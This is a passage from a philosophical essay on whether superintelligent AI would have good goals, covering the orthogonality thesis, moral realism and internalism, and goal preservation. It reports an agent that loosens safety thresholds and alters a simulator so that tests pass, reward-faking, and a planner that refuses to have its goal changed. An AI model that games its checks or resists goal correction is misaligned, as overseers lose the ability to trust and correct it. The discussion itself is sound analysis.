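Now suppose the planner had a worse predictor, one that overrated a drug in plan B and predicted it would cure 2,000 patients. It also overestimated the speed of the computers in plan A and predicted they would produce 8 trillion digits. A planner that counted cured patients would have chosen plan B and cured nobody. A planner that counted digits would have chosen plan A and, because of the error, cured 1,000 people. A better predictor corrects both errors, so each planner gets more of what it counts. As a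 result, more patients are cured if the planner counts patients, and fewer if it counts digits.

Arbital explains why a system can improve its predictions without changing its goal. An agent can work out how many digits a plan would yield, which is a question of fact, without considering whether digits are worth having. *Orthogonality*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell cubes to feed a family would work out how to make many of them, even if they found cubes boring. A different mind could act directly on the same calculations and make cubes for their own sake.

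But the planner's designer kept the goal separate from the predictor. Human brains and the neural networks behind current AI systems have no obvious scoring rule that someone could replace.

### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, grants that the thesis is trivially true of agents with a replaceable scoring rule, and tries to defend it for other kinds. He also concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent, and no agent can work properly with a goal that takes twenty years to check or five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

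Armstrong begins with ideal agents such as AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and drops those that new observations contradict. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but computable approximations exist. Hutter's definition leaves open what the reward is for, so AIXI would pursue cures for patients or digits of pi with equal skill, depending on which it was rewarded for. Armstrong concludes that, for ideal agents, the thesis seems to be true of any measurable goal.

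AIXI-tl, one of the computable versions of AIXI, cannot pursue quite every goal. Arbital notes that it can care only about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. Similarly, a version rewarded for cured patients would pursue the signal that reports the cures, and might do just as well by faking the reports.

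Armstrong then extends the argument to agents that could physically exist. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with some goal G, tasked with designing an AI that could run in our universe and would pursue G. The super-agent would find the most effective design. Although the super-agent itself could not exist, the AI it designs could, so a highly intelligent agent with goal G can exist.

There is a gap here. The super-agent would find the best possible design with goal G, but the best one might still be rather stupid if some unknown law kept efficient minds from having that goal. Armstrong's answer is to spell out what such a law would involve. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for at least one goal G:

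- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to create one;
- a human society would also fail, even if it badly wanted to succeed and had a million years;
- a rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so;
- the same is true of any alien society;
- no reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G;
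- no evolutionary pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and for a goal like calculating pi they are. If a powerful alien threatened to destroy a country unless it calculated as many digits of pi as possible, the country would surely calculate a great many. An opponent could reply that the country's final goal would still be survival, and that calculating digits would only be a means to it. But Armstrong suggests combining the roles of alien and country in one program. A simple component checks progress towards the goal G and punishes the rest of the system when progress is poor. The rest can be as intelligent as one likes, and the system as a whole pursues G.

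Even if such agents can exist, people might be unable to build them. Armstrong distinguishes two versions of this view. The first, which he calls incompleteness, is that no superintelligence people design could have certain large categories of goals. The second, convergence, is that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. A forecaster who expects intelligence to bring benevolence needs convergence to be true and the goals in that set to be good.

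Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when the designers knew about it and tried everything to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also points out that a superintelligence that only answered questions accurately would be enough to refute convergence, because a less intelligent agent with any goal could ask it which action would serve that goal best. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker, and that he hasn't proved the thesis for agents people could actually build.

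### Possible, likely and independent

People who cite the orthogonality thesis may mean any of three claims:

- Possibility: a superintelligence could have goals that are bad for people or that ignore them.
- Likelihood: the superintelligence that people build will probably have such goals.
- Independence: knowing how intelligent a system is tells us nothing about its goals.

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments concern which agents can exist, not which are likely to. A printing press can print any sequence of letters, but almost every printed book is in a readable language because people choose what to print. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of scientists ranging from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. The list shows that great intelligence and cruelty can occur together, but because Armstrong picked the names, it doesn't show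 how often they do.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Armstrong writes that real designers will probably aim at a narrow target among possible goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning. But their wording can be read as a stronger claim. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, so the thesis's name can suggest that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Armstrong argues only that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but his statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals could also mean that all combinations are about equally probable.

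Independence between intelligence and goals wouldn't make bad goals likely either. Suppose that 90 per cent of simple AI systems want what is good for people, and that 90 per cent of superintelligent ones do too. Goals are then independent of intelligence, and a superintelligence will probably be benevolent. Developers choose the training data and the reward function and test the results, and most of them don't want to build something that would kill them. People who infer from independence that bad goals are likely sometimes imagine instead that a superintelligence's goal is drawn at random from all possible goals, nearly all of which have nothing to do with human welfare.

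Some evidence suggests that intelligence and goals are not independent in existing systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which they would prefer in pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used the answers to calculate how highly each model ranked each event. The better the models did on a broad test of knowledge, the more similar their rankings were, so knowing that a model was highly capable would make its preferences easier to guess.

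The convergence of models' preferences gives little reason for optimism. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that the rankings converge because the models learn from much the same text. If so, an equally capable model with different training data could have different preferences, as the orthogonality thesis implies. Greater capability also did not bring a better grasp of human values in *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tested whether models learn the values behind people's choices or only surface patterns that go with them. All the models leaned towards the surface patterns, and the larger ones did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

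Some critics argue on evolutionary grounds that intelligence and goals are not independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values cannot be wholly separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but the needs in question are the organism's own, so the link does not imply concern for others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour more intelligence and more options will tend to win. The essay expects this process to produce agents that pursue intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips. If it is right, we can infer quite a lot about an agent's goals from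 its intelligence, but nothing that suggests it would want to solve human problems.

### Why bad goals might be likely

An argument about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have must start from how people build AI systems. The *Orthogonality* essay agrees that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and that the thesis doesn't specify which.

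Good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, but it may equally like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Any of these motives would produce a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is more intelligent and has other options. This has already happened on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

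Developers can also reward the wrong thing. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue mathematically that this becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. They consider an agent that maximises an approximation of its designer's preferences, because the real ones are too complex to write down. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, with the objective of having few outages and passing periodic safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests, whereas an incompetent agent would have left the grid much as it was.

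Their main theorem concerns how much the approximation must convey about the designer's preferences if a highly capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the average chance, across the ways the world might be, that an agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* depends on how badly things go when a powerful agent pursues an arbitrary objective, compared with the least the designer could accept. *D* grows as the value of those results approaches zero. One can think of *D* as roughly the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, and of 1/*p* as the number of alternatives the designer must list in case that one proves unattainable.

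How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the least acceptable value is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the designer must convey at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes, which an AI company could easily handle. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that describing a single acceptable outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. They relax this assumption only by grouping outcomes of equal value, so the theorem may overstate the difficulty for a system that generalises well about what people want.

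The theorem also applies only to an agent that maximises a fixed objective and judges results rather than actions. Developers can avoid such objectives, for instance by training a system to imitate what people do. But Marklund and colleagues point out that the great promise of superintelligence is to do things humans don't know how to do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can't demonstrate a cure for an agent to imitate, but can still reward the agent for curing it. The utopian accounts therefore seem to require the kind of objective the theorem covers. However, Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than no agent, even with an imperfect objective.

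These arguments make it likely that an AI system's goals will differ somewhat from what its developers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some misalignment would not be surprising, because developers often reward proxies for what they care about. But the argument for catastrophe requires goals that would lead a system to disempower humanity permanently, and not every misaligned goal would do that. An assistant that cared slightly too much about praise would be misaligned, but it might still work hard on a malaria vaccine. How far a superintelligence's goals would stray depends on the training methods and on how well developers can check the results, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't address either factor.

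### What is left of the utopian accounts

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis about as strongly as the arguments for it allow: great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will value human welfare, or anything else in particular, for its own sake. This defeats the argument that a superintelligence will cure diseases because it can. It weakens Amodei's and Altman's forecasts much less, because they already treat alignment as a condition. In the earlier formula, intelligence alone cannot raise P(A), the chance that a superintelligence wants to help, to 100 per cent, but the thesis gives no reason to put P(A) near zero.

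Optimists who expect developers to supply the motive need something like the orthogonality thesis to be true. If every superintelligence ended up with the same goal whatever its designers did, developers could only hope that goal was a good one. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can stay stable in a powerful AI system that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. If so, the thesis would be false, and a benevolent superintelligence might be impossible to build.

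## Whether knowing what is right would move a superintelligence to do it

If moral truths exist, and if learning them moves any agent to act on them, then nobody has to give a superintelligence good goals. It will discover that it ought to cure malaria and set to work. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discusses this possibility, and the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, lays out the argument behind it. It has three premises:

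1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Moral knowledge: minds can find out such truths, and a superintelligence would do so.
3. Moral internalism: sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motive to do it.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a superintelligence would act morally.

Unlike the three-step argument about curing diseases, this one includes a source for the motive. Suppose the chemist who prefers working on car paint ought to work on malaria. Her talent gave us no reason to expect a malaria drug from her, but if the premises hold, learning what she ought to do would give her a motive to look for one.

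Häggström treats moral realism as one of four possible weak points in the theory of AI goals that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed, but he calls the criticisms "far from conclusive".

Philosophers have disputed the third premise since the eighteenth century. Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone can require an action, and that a perfectly rational agent would always do what morality requires. Kant's view suggests a hopeful prediction about machines. If more intelligent systems are more rational, and more rational systems are more moral, then machines that design ever more intelligent successors will also make them ever more moral.

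The prediction that a superintelligence would do what is right assumes that intelligence comes with rationality in Kant's sense. That kind of rationality includes the capacity to recognise a moral law and act on it, as well as the ability to predict and plan. A robber who plans a flawless bank robbery is highly intelligent in the instrumental sense, but for Kant he acts against reason. A machine might likewise be highly intelligent and act against reason.

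*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), on Oxford University Press's blog, accepts that a superintelligence could grow out of a program for making paperclips or winning chess games, and that it might be extremely good at getting what it wants without being a rational agent. But the essay argues that only a rational agent could be reliably friendly, because a friendly machine has to understand first-hand what it is like to have pleasant or distressing experiences and goals that others can thwart. If Kant is right that the values of rational agents converge, the reliably friendly machines would be the ones whose values were liable to change.

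The essay also suggests how the change might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, since knowledge helps with any goal. While trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and perhaps learning of it would transform any rational agent's desires. The essay argues only that nobody can rule this out before understanding the universe. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect such a discovery, and any such purpose might have nothing to do with human welfare.

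A reader commenting on the essay objected to its account of Kant, writing that for Kantians the moral law is a purely formal principle that directs nobody towards a particular end. If so, a Kantian superintelligence might avoid deceiving or coercing people and spend the rest of its time calculating digits of pi. Kant did think that people have a duty to help others, but he left them much freedom over whom to help and how much. His morality is not demanding enough to support a forecast that most diseases will disappear within ten years.

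### Finding out what is right

A moral realist thinks that "cruelty is wrong" can be true in much the way that "seven is a prime number" is true. Seven would be prime whatever people decided, and intelligent aliens would presumably discover the same fact. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are like this, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will end up with the same moral values. The paper does not claim more than that because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how a person or a machine would discover them.

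Some opponents of moral realism are non-cognitivists, who think that moral statements mainly express attitudes and do not describe facts. Others are error theorists, who think that moral statements are meant to describe facts but fail to. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains that error theorists often argue that moral talk presupposes objective moral properties, that no such properties exist, and that moral statements are therefore systematically false. If they are right, a superintelligence that knew everything about morality would know that "cruelty is wrong" is false. It could still be kind, as error theorists often are, but its kindness would have to come from something other than moral knowledge.

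Armstrong avoided this dispute when he defended the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a version of his paper, explains that philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and that no observation can currently settle the matter. The question of which motives an AI could have, by contrast, is mainly empirical. A realist might object that the two questions are connected, because if moral knowledge motivates, some combinations of knowledge and motive are impossible. But the connection also allows a test. If engineers built a system that gave superb moral advice and consistently ignored it, they would have refuted the prediction that such a system would follow its own advice, whether or not the advice was objectively true.

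Even if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would have to find them. In a summary of his paper for the blog New Work in Philosophy, Dung gives some historical evidence that intelligence helps with this, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception, and most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of these scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and the regime dismissed them from their posts, so they had reason to leave and to oppose it however good their moral reasoning was. They also had ordinary human sympathies to begin with.

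The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that realists cannot easily explain how even humans know moral truths. Skarsaune, himself a realist, introduces her argument in *Darwin and Moral Realism* as one that realists have to face. Her premise is that evolution has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, whether or not caring for children is objectively good. Realists can deny that this influence has anything to do with moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if human moral beliefs were mostly correct. Or they can say that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths, but then they have to explain why perceiving them helped anyone survive, when caring about one's children would have helped just as much even if it were not objectively good.

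Even if a superintelligence were free of these biases because it did not evolve on the savannah, it would need some other evidence about morality. Today's AI systems learn about morality from human writing, and they pick up human errors along with human insights. They pick up errors about physics in the same way, but a more capable system could test claims about physics by running experiments, and claims in mathematics by checking proofs. It is much harder to say how it could check a moral belief. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad contend that arguments like Street's also create difficulties for people trying to align AI, and even for stating what the alignment problem is.

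A superintelligence could find some moral mistakes by looking for contradictions. Someone who believes that all pain matters equally, and also that the pain of foreigners doesn't matter, has made a mistake that a clever machine would notice. But the belief that only paperclips matter contains no contradiction, so a machine that held it consistently could not discover the mistake this way. A moral realist can answer that the belief that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, is also consistent, yet intelligent people don't believe it. Good reasoning must therefore involve more than consistency, and whatever else it involves might work for ethics too. If so, I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people in every intellectual activity, would also surpass them in ethics.

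This premise is therefore plausible if realism is true, though far from certain. Dung is willing to grant it, but he thinks a superintelligence might be better than anyone else at saying what one ought to do and still not do it.

### What internalism implies

*Meta-ethics and AI* defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. Externalists deny that this connection is necessary, according to Eggers (2015) in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*. They can agree that people who think stealing is wrong usually feel some reluctance to steal, but they would explain this by saying that most people want to do the right thing. On their view, someone without this desire could make the same judgement and feel no reluctance.

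As Dung states it, strong internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something always has either a reason or a motivation to do it. Someone can have a reason to act without being motivated to. A smoker has a reason to quit even on days when she has no inclination to, and an AI system could likewise have an excellent reason to cure malaria that had no effect on its behaviour. Dung concentrates on the version about motivation because only it predicts anything about what a superintelligence would do.

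Many philosophers think the strong form of internalism is too strong even for humans. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to visit a sick friend, and mean it, yet be unable to care. Conditional internalism allows for such cases by holding that a moral judgement motivates anyone who meets a certain condition, such as having a normal psychology or being practically rational.

Conditional internalism holds that moral judgements necessarily motivate anyone who meets some condition C, so its implications for AI depend on what C is. If C is having a normal human psychology, a superintelligence may not meet it, and the view then implies nothing about its motives. Practical rationality looks more promising, since one might expect a superintelligence to be rational. But if practical rationality just means skill at choosing means to ends, it is hard to see why moral judgements would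 have to motivate every rational agent. If it means responding to moral reasons, conditional internalism comes close to saying that moral judgements motivate those whom moral reasons motivate, and a forecaster would still have to show that the superintelligence is one of them.

The motive might also be weak. A man who thinks tax evasion is wrong may feel only a twinge of guilt as he hides his income, and that twinge is enough to count as minimal motivation. As Dung notes, many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one. An argument from internalism to a superintelligence that acts morally must therefore also show that its moral motive would be stronger than any competing ones.

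Dung sets these difficulties aside and supposes that strong internalism is true. He still thinks the argument fails, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about how moral knowledge will affect anyone. Similarly, every bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but this doesn't prevent a bachelor from marrying. It only means that he no longer counts as a bachelor once he does.

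The usual test case for internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. Imagine a professor of ethics who says that people ought to keep their promises and can expertly explain why. But she breaks her own promises whenever it suits her, and feels no discomfort. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists.

Externalists can say that the professor believes she ought to keep her promises but isn't motivated to. Strong internalists can't say this. They don't usually deny that a professor could behave as described, but they deny that she is making sincere moral judgements. Perhaps she uses the words without meaning them, or uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, which the philosopher R. M. Hare called the "inverted commas" sense. Others say that she lacks full competence with moral concepts, but she still doesn't keep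 her promises, whichever explanation is correct.

Strong internalism also allows that a superintelligence could declare that killing is wrong and then turn all humans into paperclips. It implies only that the declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

The difficulty can be put in terms of two kinds of moral knowledge:

- Theoretical grasp is the ability to tell right from wrong, explain the difference and apply it to new cases. The professor has this.
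- Sincere judgement is whatever a person has, on the internalist's view, when she genuinely thinks that she ought to do something. The professor lacks this, because she has no motive to act.

We have good grounds to expect a superintelligence to have an excellent theoretical grasp of morality. But internalism links motivation to sincere moral judgement, so the argument also needs the premise that any system with such a grasp makes sincere moral judgements. If internalism is true, that premise already implies that every such system has some motive to act on its grasp of morality, which is exactly what people who accept the orthogonality thesis deny.

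Realists have a good reply. If the professor doesn't sincerely judge that promise-breaking is wrong, then arguably she doesn't know that it is wrong, although ordinary people do. A superintelligence is supposed to exceed the best human minds in practically every field, so one might doubt that a system is a superintelligence if it lacks moral knowledge that any decent ten-year-old has.

But the professor may lack something other than information. She could pass any exam the ten-year-old could pass, and predict better than the child which acts decent people will condemn. Dung argues that on internalist accounts such people fail to make moral judgements because their judgements don't play the right part in motivating them, which has nothing to do with their intelligence. Reserving the word "superintelligence" for systems that have the motive would settle the matter only by definition.

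### What philosophers believe

The premises are common among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. They were divided on internalism, with 41.18 per cent for it and 44.80 per cent for externalism. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, which Dung thinks plays only a minor role in current debates.

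The two percentages alone show only that between about 7 and about 41 per cent of the specialists accept both premises. Multiplying them (0.6535 × 0.4118) gives about 27 per cent, but that figure would be correct only if realists were exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists.

Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, and there is an obvious explanation. Non-cognitivists think a moral judgement expresses an attitude, which makes it easy to see why it motivates. If it instead reports a fact that holds whatever anyone wants, it is harder to see why someone couldn't accept the fact and remain indifferent, as people do with most facts. If, for illustration, 30 per cent of realists and 62 per cent of the other specialists were internalists, the totals would match the survey, but only about 20 per cent of specialists would accept both realism and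 internalism. The argument depends on both views, and the reasons for holding one are often reasons to doubt the other.

Like the specialists, philosophers as a whole are divided. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, the page of survey results for this question, reports that 41.01 per cent of the 1,429 philosophers who answered favoured internalism and 39.33 per cent externalism. A comparison with the 2009 survey counts the answers differently, and in it internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent while externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent. The question doesn't distinguish strong from conditional internalism, so the share who hold the strong form is presumably smaller than any of these figures for internalism.

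The popularity of a view isn't the probability that it is true, but a forecaster who wants to use the argument has to give each step some probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold. She might give moral realism a 65 per cent chance, and think that if it is true, a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of discovering the moral truths. If she then thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that discovering them would give the system a moral motive strong enough to override its others, the argument adds about 6 per cent to her estimate that the system will act morally. If she raises the last figure to 50 per cent, it adds about 29 per cent. Her answer depends mostly on how strong the motive would be in a mind unlike ours, which the survey didn't cover.

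### Indifference to Tuesdays

Some realists would say that this overstates the importance of motivation, because certain goals are so senseless that no sufficiently intelligent being could keep them. They can cite an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, but beforehand he prefers "great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day".

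Parfit thought this preference irrational, and most people would agree, since the day of the week has nothing to do with how much the pain hurts. A realist can then argue by analogy. Just as any really intelligent being would see that it makes no sense to care about Wednesday's pain and ignore Tuesday's, a superintelligence would see that relieving suffering is worthwhile and filling the universe with paperclips isn't, and it would change its goals accordingly.

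Bostrom replies that he need not decide whether the man is irrational, as long as the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. Suppose the man needs an operation that will cause pain of 9 out of 10 on Tuesday or 2 out of 10 on Wednesday. He knows both numbers but gives no weight to the Tuesday pain, so he books Tuesday. If he learned more about anaesthetics and revised the 9 to 9.4, he would still book Tuesday. He makes no mistake of prediction or means-ends reasoning in planning the operation, so more skill at either wouldn't help him.

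He does have a practical problem, though. On Monday he would pay a small fee to have the operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when he minds the pain again, he would pay to move it to Wednesday, and on Wednesday he would pay to move it to the following Tuesday. The clinic could charge him two fees a week indefinitely. An intelligent man would foresee this, so he would have an instrumental reason to change his preferences, or at least to book appointments he can't move.

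The example gives some support to the idea that intelligence puts pressure on strange goals, but the pressure comes from a conflict between what the man wants on Tuesdays and what he wants on other days. A paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day, so the receptionist would gain nothing from it. If its goal is irrational, the irrationality doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

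Bostrom extends his reply to morality. Suppose there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would comprehend, and that anyone who fully comprehends them acts on them. An agent might still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking some other faculty needed for full rationality or for comprehending the moral facts. Such an agent could be very powerful without being fully rational.

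Realists may find this division between faculties artificial, because general intelligence isn't divided by subject. People whose ancestors needed to find food and avoid predators can now prove theorems about infinite sets. If general reasoning can extend so far beyond its original uses, we should be surprised if a mind excelled at every subject except what is worth doing.

The comparison with mathematics is the best reason to doubt that a superintelligence would fail to understand morality, and it supports the claim that the system would reach the right answers in ethics. It gives much less support to the claim that those answers would then determine the system's decisions, because proving a theorem about infinite sets doesn't usually give a mathematician a new final goal.

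### A weaker claim for moral knowledge

A realist can avoid many of these objections by claiming less. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, argues that superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral, not that they necessarily are. It assumes that there are moral facts, that intelligence tends to cause true beliefs and therefore true moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, and since those beliefs will probably be true, the agents will probably be moral.

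According to a footnote in the essay, the step about motives requires that, in sufficiently rational agents, believing something is wrong creates some motivation not to do it, though other motives could outweigh it. The essay concedes that a strong externalist can reject this step, and that the argument does not challenge the weakest form of the orthogonality thesis, on which an intelligent paperclip maximiser is merely possible.

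A single amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who doesn't care about morality, refutes the claim that knowing what is right motivates all possible minds, but the weaker claim that it usually does allows for exceptions. Most people who become convinced that something is wrong are at least somewhat less inclined to do it. If AI systems are like people in this respect, better moral knowledge would tend to improve their behaviour.

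How much a system's goals would improve with intelligence depends on the size of the effects. One reader replied to the essay that even if intelligence pushes toward morality, the push might be slight or something else might push the other way. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and true moral beliefs is 0.5, and so is the correlation between true moral beliefs and good goals. Both are fairly strong by the standards of psychology. If intelligence affects goals only through moral beliefs, its correlation with good goals is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it also affects goals in other ways, for example by making it easier to get away with wrongdoing, the overall correlation could even be negative.

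Even a correlation of 0.25 would give the optimist some support. On a simple linear model, a mind ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would have goals two and a half standard deviations better than average, better than those of more than 99 in 100 people. But nobody has measured these correlations in such minds, and a pattern found among people needn't continue so far beyond the human range. People who differ in intelligence still share most of their emotions, and nearly all of them grew up depending on others. Those emotions and that dependence may be what lead people to act on their moral beliefs, and greater intelligence wouldn't supply them to a machine that lacked them.

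The essay's critics have little better evidence. Another reader used PersonalityMap, an AI model that predicts correlations between psychological traits, to see how scores on an American university entrance test relate to statements loosely connected with doing good. It predicted no meaningful positive correlation. The model was predicting what people would report about themselves, and the reader admitted that the results couldn't be extrapolated to AI.

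*Against Coercion* goes further than this essay, but only for an AI system that is "a genuine moral agent". It argues that if there are objective moral values, such a system will come to share them, whether or not its designers want that. The paper also says that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, so an agent will keep the moral law only if it cares enough about doing so. A forecaster who relies on this argument would have to explain how an AI system would come to care without its designers' help, since the values are supposed to prevail even against their wishes.

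## Whether reflection and learning would improve its goals

A superintelligence might arrive at better goals without discovering any moral truth. A man who has spent twenty years getting rich may ask himself what the money is for, find no answer and start paying for malaria nets. He doesn't need an opinion about moral realism to do this. An optimist can hope that a system with a pointless goal would also question it, and that a more intelligent system would do so sooner.

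### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this possibility against the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reduce that argument to two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis holds for intelligence in Bostrom's instrumental sense, but a system would need more of the general intelligence people have to escape human control. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

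Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence could question its goals because it can step back from a task. A chess program that knows only the board is no danger. An adult playing against a small child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

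But the general never asks whether to win the war, and the adult presumably wanted the child to be happy before the game began. Both change their instrumental goals to serve something they already want, as any good planner does.

Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who warn about AI expect such a system to realise that "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume the system could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

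Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that being able to consider a claim differs from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that people can, but it would be less likely than people to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Another thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a system that wants only to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins, so the claim is false and a superintelligence would reject it.

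One might object that this lets the system define "negative utility" to suit itself. Häggström therefore tries a definition that doesn't depend on the system's goal, such as the number of times someone breaks the Ten Commandments. The system could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but it would have no reason to care, unless moral internalism or something like it is true.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

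Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals. It might lack the ability to reflect on them, have the ability but not use it, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect less of a superintelligence.

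Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because a system's goals are what it acts towards. He thinks how often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question, but he expects it would hardly ever change them, for a reason Bostrom and Omohundro also gave.

For example, suppose the planner that chose between curing patients and calculating digits of pi scores its plans by counting digits, and can now also replace that scoring rule with one that counts patients.

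1. Replacing the rule is an action like any other, so the planner predicts what it would lead to.
2. With the new rule, the planner would choose plan A, which cures patients but yields only 1 trillion digits.
3. The planner has to score this outcome now, before any replacement, so it uses the old rule and gives it 1 trillion points.
4. If it keeps the old rule, it will choose plan B and get 5 trillion points.
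5. It therefore keeps the old rule.

The planner has reflected on its goal and made no mistake. A more intelligent planner would predict more accurately how many digits it would lose by changing the rule, but it would still measure the loss in digits. For the same reason, a planner that counted patients would refuse to switch to counting digits.

Bostrom calls this reason to keep one's final goals "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive. A program that can copy itself to another computer has no need to protect the original, as long as the copy has the same goals.

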